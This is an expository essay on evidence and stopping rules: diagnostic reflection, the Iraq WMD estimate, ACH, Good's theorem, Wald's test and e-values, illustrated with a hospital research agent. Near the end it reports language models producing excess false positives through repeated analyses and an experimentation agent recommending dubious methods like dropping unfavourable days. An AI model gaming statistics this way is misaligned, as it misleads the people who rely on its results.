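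Mamede and Schmidt object that Ilgen and colleagues asked for all the candidate diagnoses in advance, which leaves little room for new ideas. They think doctors should start with one diagnosis and use the findings that contradict it to think of others. They may be right, but they also say that the effect of such variations needs more research. If the benefit depends on such a small change in the instructions, it will be hard to reproduce in a busy clinic.

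It is also unclear whether the lists themselves help. *Think twice* (Mamede, Hautz, Berendonk and colleagues, 2020) studied internal medicine physicians in Switzerland who returned to a case to reconsider their first diagnosis. Their accuracy improved whichever type of reflection they used. Much of the benefit may come from looking at the evidence again.

Another experiment by Sibbald and colleagues supports this explanation. Residents examined a simulator that reproduced the signs of heart disease, made a diagnosis and then checked it against a list. The list helped only if they could examine the simulator again. Going back to the evidence isn't always enough, though, because rereading alone did not help the experts who checked their ECGs. Most plausibly, doctors need to look at the evidence again, and a list helps when it directs them to something they overlooked.

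### How large is the average benefit?

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find small to moderate benefits. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, reviewed 44 studies with 4,380 participants. They estimated that guided reflection had an effect of 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). They could not calculate a combined effect for checklists, bias workshops or any other remedy because the studies had too many methodological problems.

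*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) combined 29 studies of tools that doctors could use at work, with 2,732 participants. The results varied widely, but less so after the researchers removed three studies that trained participants with the tool beforehand. The average effect was then 0.20 (0.10 to 0.29). If diagnostic scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average person with a tool does better than about 58% of people without one. For an effect of 0.38, the figure is about 65%. In its 2025 primer, UCSF CODEX still relies on this analysis and describes the likely improvements as "modest".

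Staal, Hooftman and colleagues found no factor that led to significantly larger improvements. The evidence for supplying content, such as candidate diagnoses or findings to check, therefore comes from a few direct comparisons like those of Shimizu and Sibbald. These comparisons are still better evidence on this question than a meta-analysis, because the studies in a meta-analysis differ in their participants, cases and tools all at once, which can hide a real difference between types of tool. But there are too few direct comparisons to show how large the advantage of content is.

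### Why hard cases benefit more

A check can correct wrong answers, but it can also lead people to abandon right ones. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that the check corrects, and *h* the share of right answers that it leads people to abandon. The check then changes accuracy by (1 − *p*)*r* − *ph*.

Suppose a check corrects 30% of wrong answers but makes 5% of right ones wrong. On hard cases, where only 40% of first answers are right, accuracy rises by 16 percentage points. On easy cases, where 90% are right, it falls by 1.5 points, because so few answers are wrong that the check introduces more errors than it corrects.

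These numbers are invented, but the trials broadly fit the pattern. Deliberate reflection helped residents with complex cases but not simple ones. AHRQ reports that checklists also seem to help more with complex cases, although one study found a benefit in simple cases too. Experiments often use harder cases than most clinicians see, so they may overstate the benefit in everyday practice.

Difficulty also depends on what the doctor knows. In one experiment that Mamede and Schmidt describe, medical students and residents diagnosed the same cases. Reflection helped the students on the simple cases, which were challenging for them. On the complex cases, they did worse with reflection than with a quick diagnosis. They probably lacked the knowledge to correct their mistakes, so *r* was low, and the extra analysis could still lead them to abandon a correct first impression.

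AHRQ points out that doctors often can't tell in advance which cases are difficult but within their competence, so it is hard to check only those cases, even though that would make sense. A doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis may think the case is easy.

### What the checks cost

Checks take time. A checklist trial registered on MedPath sets aside two minutes per patient for the doctor to review a list of possible diagnoses. AHRQ warns that checklists can also lead doctors to order more laboratory tests and scans, and that most studies have not measured such harms. Because careful analysis takes too much time and effort for every patient, UCSF CODEX recommends saving it for high-risk moments, such as handovers between teams. The man with the brain tumour might have benefited from such a check, since doctors stopped treating his diagnosis as uncertain as he passed from team to team.

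A checklist can also make doctors too reluctant to diagnose. *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* tested checklists for mental disorders on therapists diagnosing written cases. Therapists with checklists were less likely to diagnose an absent disorder but more likely to miss a real one. They were also more confident in their decisions, which could make the missed disorders harder to catch later.

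People who become more accurate don't necessarily get better at judging when they are right. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, students who reflected on pictures of skin conditions became more accurate, but their confidence barely changed and did not match their accuracy any better.

The studies of deliberate reflection are also limited because they used written cases that already contained all the information needed for a diagnosis, whereas doctors in a clinic and research agents have to collect it. If the hospital's agent listed what it would expect to find under each explanation, it might notice that it didn't know when the laboratory had changed its test. It would still have to find out, and the studies did not test that step.

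## What must intelligence analysts do before they issue a judgement, and does it work?

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stockpiles of chemical weapons and no revived nuclear programme.

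Two official inquiries traced how the analysts had become so sure. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004, and the WMD Commission, a presidential commission, published its *Case Study* in 2005. Both put much of the blame on how analysts had handled thin evidence, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments. The agencies have since adopted formal rules and techniques to prevent a repeat, and researchers have experimentally tested the best known of these techniques.

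### How suspicion became certainty

The analysts had good reasons to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons, and before the 1991 Gulf War it had hidden a nuclear programme far larger than US agencies suspected. Later it obstructed United Nations inspectors. The WMD Commission accepts that it was reasonable to start from the hypothesis that Iraq still had hidden weapons. But over time analysts stopped treating this as a hypothesis and in effect began to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have them.

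For example, Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies concluded that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Yet the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts dismissed this as a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove.

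Such reasoning breaks a basic rule of probability. If finding a weapons site would make a weapons programme more likely, then searching and finding nothing must make it less likely. Skilful concealment can shrink that effect but cannot reverse it. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002, they found no biological weapons work at a vaccine institute that the estimate had named as a suspect site. Analysts put this down to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception.

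The presumption also affected what the agencies looked for. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the instructions for collecting information from human sources were based on the assumption that Iraq had the weapons. Collectors were to find out how much Iraq was producing and where it had hidden its stocks, but not whether the weapons existed. The hospital's research agent made the same mistake when it planned to look for the source of an outbreak but not to check whether there was one.

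Some of the evidence was also much weaker than it looked. Almost everything the agencies believed about mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, whom they could not question directly and who had made it up. The WMD Commission adds that the president's daily briefings could make information seem confirmed when several reports on a topic all came from one source. When a research agent finds the same claim on five websites, they may likewise all have taken it from one source.

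The Senate committee uses the term "layering" for building judgements on earlier judgements without much new evidence. In one case, analysts thought that one type of tanker truck might be a sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. They judged, largely because of the truck, that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They then concluded, largely from that judgement, that Iraq had resumed production and had stockpiled up to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. Readers of the estimate saw this conclusion but not the doubtful judgements behind it.

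If each of the three steps was 70% likely to be right given that the one before it was right (an invented figure), the whole chain was about 34% likely to be right (0.7³). Iraq could still have had the weapons even if the truck had nothing to do with them, but nobody could responsibly report the weapons as fact on this basis.

### Why the existing checks did not help

The agencies already had procedures for challenging assumptions. In devil's advocacy, someone argues the best case against the prevailing view. A red team is a separate group that challenges a judgement, often by taking the adversary's point of view. The Senate committee found that nobody used these procedures on the central assumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, because nobody saw a need to. The residents who could choose which diagnoses to revise had the same problem on a smaller scale.

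The agencies also wrote the estimate in less than three weeks and did not send the draft to peer reviewers or outside experts. A senior official later told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". He may have been right about the experts he had in mind, but in that case he needed others who were more likely to disagree.

In the one review that took place, the CIA asked contractors to analyse the aluminium tubes but gave them only its own information, and they finished in a day. The committee saw this as a rationalisation of the existing view rather than a challenge to it. A checker that sees only the evidence selected by the people it is checking will probably repeat their mistake.

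PBS reported a partial defence from the CIA's John McLaughlin. He said the judgements were not unreasonable when the agencies made them. He conceded that the agencies should not have published the summary at the front of the estimate without sufficient caveats, but said the full text, which apparently not every reader had read, explained the doubts and dissents much more fully. This is a weak defence of a document written for busy people. The committee also found that some of the stated doubts wrongly implied that Iraq might have even more weapons than the analysts had estimated.

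Hindsight could have distorted both inquiries, as it distorted the physicians' judgements in the Zwaan study. The Senate committee's staff tried to guard against it by setting aside post-war discoveries, as far as possible, until they had analysed the earlier evidence. The WMD Commission doubts that even an extraordinary effort would have settled the question, since only a handful of Iraqis knew about some of the decisions to abandon the weapons. It faults the analysts for failing to recognise and admit how weak their evidence was. That standard is fair, because the analysts could have reported a strong suspicion based on the evidence they had.

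### What analysts must now tell their readers

*Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets out the rules that US intelligence analysts must now follow. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, first issued the standards in 2007, and the U.S. Intelligence Community dates their latest approval to June 2023. Nine standards apply to the analysis itself, and four of them address what went wrong over Iraq.

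Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including how each source got its information and what might have biased it. They should also explain which sources matter most to the main judgements. If the Iraq estimate had done this, its readers would have learned how much depended on Curveball.

Analysts must also express uncertainty in fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Separately, they can state how confident they are in the basis for the judgement. ODNI forbids them to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. For instance, analysts might judge an outbreak likely but have low confidence in that judgement because the evidence is poor.

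Analysts must keep information distinct from assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it, explain what follows if it is wrong, and where appropriate say what new evidence would change the judgement. The key assumptions check is the technique for finding such assumptions. Analysts list everything that must be true for their conclusion to hold, including what seems too obvious to mention, and ask why they believe each item and when it might fail. For Iraq, the list would have included "if Iraq hides a purchase, the purchase is for weapons". The Senate committee notes that Iraq routinely hid purchases of legitimate goods too, partly because the official channels were slow.

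Finally, analysts must identify and assess plausible alternatives. ODNI says this matters most when uncertainty is large or when an unlikely event would have serious consequences.

Under these rules, the hospital's agent could not simply have reported that an outbreak doubled infections in March. It would have had to write something like: "An outbreak is likely. The main evidence is one news story, which quotes a patient's relative. This assumes that the laboratory did not change its test and staff did not change what they record." The managers would then have known to ask the laboratory and the staff about those changes.

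But an analyst can follow all these rules and still publish a judgement based on one news story, because the standards cover what analysts tell readers about their sources and don't set a minimum amount of evidence. ODNI also requires analysis to arrive in time for people to act on it, and tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

ODNI enforces the standards partly by reviewing hundreds of finished products, which is too late to stop a bad one. The agencies must also run their own reviews. A high score in such a review shows that the author was open about the evidence, but the conclusion could still be wrong.

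### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known technique for comparing alternatives is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised it to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that seems to fit. His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for colleagues on such problems between 1978 and 1986. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method for controversial issues, where analysts want a record of what they considered.

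Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, list its eight steps:

1. Identify all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Rate every item against every hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
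5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine them.

Working along the rows distinguishes ACH from an ordinary list of arguments. An analyst who considers one hypothesis at a time can collect many facts in its favour without noticing that most of them fit rival hypotheses equally well.

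Suppose the hospital's agent has three pieces of evidence. Recorded infections doubled in March. Nearby hospitals, which exchange many patients with this one but are not covered by the new reporting rule, saw no rise. The laboratory changed its test on 1 March.

| Evidence | Outbreak | New test | New reporting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded infections doubled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearby hospitals saw no rise | −1 | 1 | 1 |
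| Laboratory changed its test on 1 March | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−1** | **0** | **0** |

The matrix is of some use because it shows that the doubling, the most striking fact, does not help identify the cause. It also ranks the outbreak last, but that ranking is based on a single item. An outbreak can stay within one hospital, so at step 6 the agent should treat the ranking with caution.

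However, the new test and the new reporting rule tie at zero, because ACH counts only contradictions and no item contradicts either explanation. The third item still clearly favours the test, since a change of test on exactly that date would be a coincidence if the reporting rule had caused the rise. A probability calculation would separate the two by comparing how likely the item is under each explanation. Even adding up all the ratings would separate them, with 4 for the test and 2 for the rule.

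Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule in step 5 comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", however many white swans people have seen. But most questions in intelligence are about particular events, as is the question of what caused a hospital's figures in March. A single contrary fact rarely rules out an explanation of a particular event, and favourable facts can make the explanation much more probable.

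The word "consistent" is also ambiguous. The third item is consistent with an outbreak in the sense that a laboratory can change its test during one, but not in the sense that anyone would have predicted the change from the outbreak. Two careful analysts could therefore fill in the same matrix differently.

### Do analysts reach better conclusions with it?

In an early experiment, Lehner and colleagues (2008) gave 24 people evidence in stages, first favouring one hypothesis and later another. They measured confirmation bias by whether people who were confident in the first hypothesis also tended to read later evidence as supporting it. ACH reduced this bias in participants without experience of analysis but not in experienced ones, partly because the experienced participants were less biased to begin with. It did not seem to make anyone more willing to switch hypotheses. With so few participants,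 these results are only suggestive.

Mandel and colleagues ran a larger trial with 50 British intelligence analysts and randomly assigned half of them to train in ACH and then use it. All 50 had to work out which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (Acanda 5%, Bango 20%, Conda 30%, Dengo 45%). They also had 12 clues, such as the man's age and language, and knew what percentage of each tribe fitted each clue. If the clues are treated as independent, the man is most likely a Conda (46%), followed by Dengo (31%), Bango (15%) and Acanda (8%).

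*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) is based on the same trial and examines the analysts' written working. These are the main results of both papers.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
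| Took the tribes' population shares into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Conclusion agreed with their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Correlation between their ratings of the clues' usefulness and the true values | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The difference in average error was not statistically significant, so the trial does not prove that ACH makes analysts less accurate. But the confidence interval runs from a 0.11 increase in error to a 0.02 decrease, so ACH is unlikely to improve accuracy much on this task.

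The last row is the best result for ACH. Analysts who used it were much better at recognising which clues were informative, presumably because they had compared every clue with every tribe. But this didn't lead them to better conclusions. Analysts without ACH who judged the clues well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but there was almost no such connection among those who used ACH.

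This may be partly because ACH has no step for considering how common each possibility was to begin with. On the 12 clues alone, the Acanda are narrowly the most likely tribe, but they become the least likely once each tribe's share of the population is included. Counting contradictions doesn't help either. If a clue counts against a tribe whenever fewer than half its members fit it, the Acanda, Bango and Conda tie with five clues against each, and the Dengo, the second most likely tribe, come last with seven. In the experiment, 20 of the 25 analysts using ACH ranked at least two tribes equal, compared with 3 of the 16 who did not use it.

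Other tests have also been discouraging. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people received the evidence. In an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), people playing the part of analysts gave probabilities that were no more accurate with ACH than without it.

Arithmetic done after the analysts had finished did reduce error. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 1, which cut the average error by 35%. When they also averaged the answers of all 50 analysts, the total reduction was 61%. Part of this is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But unlike averaging random numbers, averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes.

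An AI model can easily fill in a matrix for every question, so structured techniques might suit research agents better than they suit busy analysts. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models inconclusive evidence from fields such as accident investigation and asked for hypotheses worth pursuing. In one condition, the models could choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH. Another AI model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted its verdicts into ratings. Without the techniques, the best and worst models were more than 360 points apart.

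The effect of the techniques ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's initial strength barely predicted whether it would benefit. The experiment tested the quality of the hypotheses rather than whether a conclusion was true, and it did not isolate the effect of ACH. Still, the results from Zhong and colleagues are a good reason to test any such procedure on the model that will use it.

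### What the defenders reply

Mandel and colleagues also tested how well analysts ranked the hypotheses, which addresses a possible objection from supporters of ACH that it is meant for ranking and not for producing exact probabilities. The correlation between the analysts' rankings and the correct one averaged 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mandel and colleagues concede that the answers in both groups carried little information about which tribes were more likely, which made any difference harder to detect.

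Another reply is that the analysts did not really use ACH. They had only half a day's training, and just 5 of the 25 followed the instruction to count only the evidence against each tribe. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides. The trial is therefore weak evidence about ACH performed exactly as Heuer intended, but it does show what happens when an agency teaches the method to its staff, which is what a manager needs to know. Counting the evidence on both sides was the analysts' main departure from the instructions, and it was arguably an improvement, as the hospital matrix shows.

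Heuer also valued the record that ACH leaves, because other people can see how the analyst reached a judgement. This is an advantage if the record is accurate. In the trial, however, 9 of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so a supervisor who read only the matrix would have misunderstood their reasoning.

Heuer also suggested that ACH helps groups discuss their disagreements, but there is little evidence on this. In one small study of three-person student groups that all used ACH, confirmation bias persisted in every group and was stronger where members started with similar beliefs. The study had no comparison group without ACH, so it can't establish whether the method reduced the bias.

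The most serious objection is that the tribe problem was too neat, since intelligence analysts rarely receive a complete list of hypotheses and a percentage for every clue. Dhami and colleagues answer that if ACH fails on an easy problem, there is no reason to expect it to succeed on a murky one. That is persuasive for steps 3 to 5, where analysts rate the evidence and add up the scores, but less so for step 1, which is meant to make them think of alternative hypotheses. The task supplied all four hypotheses, so that step could not help.

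The participants may also have had too little of the fault that ACH is meant to correct. In the tribe experiment, most analysts without ACH already weighed evidence on both sides, and 14 of the 25 drew a matrix like ACH's without being told to. None of them had a long-held belief about which tribe the man belonged to. The Iraq analysts did start with a long-held belief, and the Senate committee found that they gave no serious consideration to other explanations. Requiring them to write down "Iraq has no active programme" and compare it with the evidence might have helped, and no experiment has ruled this out.

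There is a reasonable case for requiring analysts to list alternatives and ask which evidence separates them, but the case for choosing among them by counting contradictions is poor. Techniques such as the key assumptions check and devil's advocacy have less evidence behind them than their wide use suggests. Mandel and colleagues point out that agencies adopted most structured techniques because they seemed sensible, and made little effort to test them.

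### Do analysts need more information?

Heuer's book chapter *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999) argues that a lack of information is often not the main obstacle to an accurate judgement. It questions agencies' practice of often responding to a failure by collecting more information. Heuer's best-known example is an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic with eight experienced handicappers, who predict the results of horse races.

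Collins describes the set-up in *Additional information*. Slovic showed the handicappers a list of 88 facts that might be available about a horse, such as its recent results and the weight it would carry. They chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts they would most like to have. They then predicted the leading finishers in a series of races, first with 5 facts about each horse and then with more.

On average, the handicappers' accuracy did not improve with more information. Three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. But all eight became steadily more confident. With five facts, their confidence had roughly matched their accuracy, and by the end they were overconfident.

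The experiment had only eight participants, and its result does not mean that five facts are enough for everyone. The handicappers knew their subject and asked for the most useful facts first, so the later ones probably added little. A research agent that doesn't know what matters may not find the decisive fact until late in its search. The experiment is better evidence that confidence can rise with the amount of information even when the information doesn't help.

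Any rule that lets an agent conclude after finding a certain number of sources gives the same weight to a fact that fits every explanation as to one that rules most of them out. It may also count one informant several times. And it can delay a sound conclusion by requiring five more sources when a single entry in the laboratory's records has already settled the matter.

The six citations in the hospital agent's first report would have satisfied a rule requiring six sources, but not a rule requiring one fact that would be surprising if the laboratory had merely changed its test.

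## How much evidence is enough in theory?

Slovic's handicappers became more confident with extra facts but no more accurate. An ideal reasoner would not have this problem. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who reasons perfectly can never expect to do worse by looking at more evidence before deciding, if the evidence takes no time or money to get. In theory, then, an agent should stop searching only because searching takes time or money. How much evidence it needs depends on how much time and money more searching would take and how much harm a mistake would do.

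### Why free evidence is worth having

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the history of the puzzle that Good was answering. The philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined betting on a horse called Eclipse. One estimate of its chances is based only on the fact that the champion jockey is riding, and another is based on many other facts as well. Each is correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked why we should prefer the better-informed one. Good answered that acting on the better-informed estimate does at least as well on average. Torsell shows that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had left another in an unpublished note.

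The proof compares deciding now with looking first. Let *e* stand for a possible result of the observation, and let U(*a* | *e*) be the expected value of action *a* for an agent that knows the result. An agent that decides now must take one action whatever the result would have been. An agent that looks first can take the best action for each result. Their expected values are the left and right sides of this inequality:

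maxₐ Σₑ P(*e*) U(*a* | *e*) ≤ Σₑ P(*e*) maxₐ U(*a* | *e*)

The right side can't be smaller, because an agent that gathers the evidence first could still take the same action whatever it finds. The two sides are equal if one action is best for every possible result, so evidence that could not change the decision has no value.

The proof of Good's theorem requires that the agent's hypotheses exclude one another and cover every possibility, and that the observation require no time, money or other resources. The agent must also update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action, which people and language models often fail to do. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent that anchors on a misleading news story, and that agent may do worse for having read it.

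Looking at the evidence must also leave the value of each action unchanged. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Finding out who the villain is would spoil the novel. Something similar could happen at the hospital if the agent's questions prompted staff to record more infections.

### The hospital's figures as probabilities

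In an example with invented numbers, the hospital's agent starts by assigning a 50% probability to an outbreak, 30% to the new test and 20% to the new reporting rule. It then learns that nearby hospitals saw no rise and that the laboratory changed its test on 1 March. It multiplies each explanation's probability by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

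| | Outbreak | New test | New reporting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of no rise nearby | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Updated probability** | **25%** | **45%** | **30%** |
| Chance of a test change on 1 March | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Updated probability** | **5%** | **88%** | **7%** |

The calculation separates the new test from the reporting rule, which the matrix of competing hypotheses left tied.

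A search can be worthwhile even if it leaves the agent less sure of its best answer. Before the first piece of evidence, the agent's best answer was an outbreak, at 50%. Afterward, it was the new test, at only 45%. But if nearby hospitals had seen a rise, which had a 40% chance, the probability of an outbreak would have been 87.5%. Averaged over both results, an agent that looks first names the right cause 62% of the time, compared with 50% for one that doesn't.

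### When does another search pay for itself?

Suppose a wrong conclusion wastes 100 hours of hospital staff time. If the agent names the new test at 88%, it has a 12% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is 12 hours. A check that would settle the question for certain is therefore worth doing only if it takes less than 12 hours.

*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies this reasoning to people who search through documents, such as patent examiners. Under its rule, they should stop once even perfect information would not be worth what it takes to get it. A searcher can apply this rule without knowing how good the next document will be.

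Real checks are imperfect and usually worth less. Suppose the agent could ask ward staff whether more patients than usual seemed ill, and they would say yes 80% of the time in an outbreak and 30% of the time otherwise. A yes would lower the probability of the new test to 81%, and a no would raise it to 92%. The agent would name the new test either way, so the answer is relevant evidence but worth nothing for this decision.

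However, an agent that values each search separately may stop too early. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) studies agents that pay for each tool. When a task needs a complete set of tools, another tool adds value only if it completes the set. Likewise, the date of the test change may be useless until the agent also knows exactly when the count began to rise, so the agent should sometimes value two searches together.

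In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents that must decide whether to ask the user a question or act on what they know. The agent weighs the expected benefit of the answer against the user's effort in answering. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds and other baselines. The result is encouraging, but an agent asking about a flight usually has a much clearer list of possible answers than one investigating a hospital's figures.

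### Thresholds for testing and treating

Doctors have used a version of this calculation for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without further testing. Between them, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

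If no test is available, there is only one threshold. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above *H* / (*B* + *H*). A safe and effective treatment has a low threshold, so a doctor can be right to give it to a patient who probably doesn't have the disease.

Suppose the hospital can close a ward, which saves the equivalent of 300 hours if there is an outbreak and wastes 100 if there isn't. Without a test, closing the ward is worthwhile if the probability of an outbreak is above 25%. Suppose the managers can also order a laboratory comparison of patients' samples, which uses the equivalent of 10 hours, detects 90% of outbreaks and gives a false alarm in 10% of other cases. The comparison is worthwhile between about 7% (the testing threshold) and 67% (the test-treatment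 threshold). The managers should therefore order it at the agent's starting probability of 50%, but at 5% they should keep the ward open without testing.

The same thresholds could have guided the doctors who treated the man with the brain tumour. If the growth of the masses had brought the probability of vasculitis back between the two thresholds, the doctors should have tested again.

### Wald's sequential test

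During the Second World War, the US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better, as the online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts. The standard method was to fix the number of test firings in advance, say 1,000, and judge the result at the end. Garret Schuyler, a Navy captain, objected that this could be wasteful, because an experienced officer might see much earlier that one design was clearly better. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

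In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), Wald proposed deciding after every observation whether to accept one hypothesis, accept the other or continue. The test tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence so far is under one hypothesis than under the other. If α and β are the acceptable rates of the two kinds of error, testing stops when the ratio rises to (1 − β)/α or falls to β/(1 − α). For error rates of 5%, these limits are 19 and 1/19.

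Suppose the hospital's agent is comparing two explanations, the new test and an outbreak, and each source it finds is three times as likely under the new test. Two independent sources give a ratio of 9, so the agent continues. A third brings it to 27, so it can stop. But if two of the three sources copied the other, they would have appeared whichever explanation was true. Each copy has a ratio of 1, so the total stays at 3.

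In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average. The limits are slightly stricter than necessary, because the last observation often pushes the ratio well past them. A simulation in the lecture had target error rates of 5% and 10%, but the actual rates were 1.2% and 2.2%. The two hypotheses were easy to tell apart, and the test stopped after 1.6 observations on average.

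Wald's test doesn't take into account how likely each explanation was to begin with, so a ratio above 19 doesn't mean that the favoured explanation is 95% likely. If the initial probabilities had been 10% for the new test and 90% for an outbreak, a ratio of 27 in favour of the new test would raise its probability to only 75%. The analysts who used ACH on the tribe problem left out much the same information when they ignored each tribe's share of the population.

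### What goes wrong when an agent stops at a good result

Unlike Wald's limits, the threshold in an ordinary significance test does not allow for repeated checking. Such a test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers often accept a finding when *p* is below 0.05, which limits false positives to 5% if they test once, at a sample size they chose in advance. If they test ten times as the data come in and stop at the first *p* below 0.05, the rate rises to about 19%. If they keep adding data and testing indefinitely, they are certain to get a *p* below 0.05 eventually, even when there is no real effect. Statisticians call this problem optional stopping.

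Language models also make more errors when they try many analyses of the same data. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven models each analysed 240 experiments from which the researchers had removed any effect. Over ten rounds, the models tried different statistical adjustments and saw the p-value each time. They found false positives in 9.6–12.5% of experiments, when the rate should have been 5%.

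When the models had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4–7.9%. It rose back to 8.8–12.1% when the researchers ran all the same analyses on the complete data and kept the most significant result. So the restriction helped because the models fixed each analysis before seeing the data, not because it led them to propose better analyses.

Agents may also encourage people to search for a favourable result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. In some sessions it recommended dubious methods, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. People used to be limited by the time these searches took, but an agent can run another comparison in very little time.

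A research agent can make the same mistake without calculating any p-values. Suppose it is looking for evidence of an outbreak, and each page it opens has a 5% chance of appearing to provide some by accident. If it stops at the first page that does, it has about a 40% chance of stopping within ten pages.

Bayesian statisticians object that the reason a researcher stopped makes no difference. As *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains, the probability that Bayes' rule gives depends only on the starting probabilities and the likelihood of the data. The hospital's agent would therefore get the same 88% whether it had planned to stop after two pieces of evidence or stopped because it liked the answer. This is correct if the agent counts everything it found, including the nine pages that did not support an outbreak, and uses reasonable likelihoods.

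### How e-values allow for repeated looks

E-values give a guarantee about error rates that holds whenever the agent stops. An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis, such as "there is no effect". It can't be negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives the likelihood ratio as the simplest example. The agent multiplies the e-values as evidence comes in, provided that each one's expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 given everything seen before it.

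Statisticians often explain this in terms of gambling. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair. A gambler starts with £1 and bets half their money on heads each time, at even odds, so heads multiplies the money by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. With a fair coin, the gambler can't expect to make a profit. Eight heads in a row would turn the £1 into more than £25, which is strong evidence that the coin is not fair.

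If the coin is fair, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, however long the game goes on. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at £20 would end up with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This is an example of Ville's inequality, which limits the chance of ever reaching 1/α to at most α. An agent can therefore check after every observation, stop when its total reaches 20, and keep its error rate to at most 5%. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) stresses that the underlying theorem places no restriction on when to stop.

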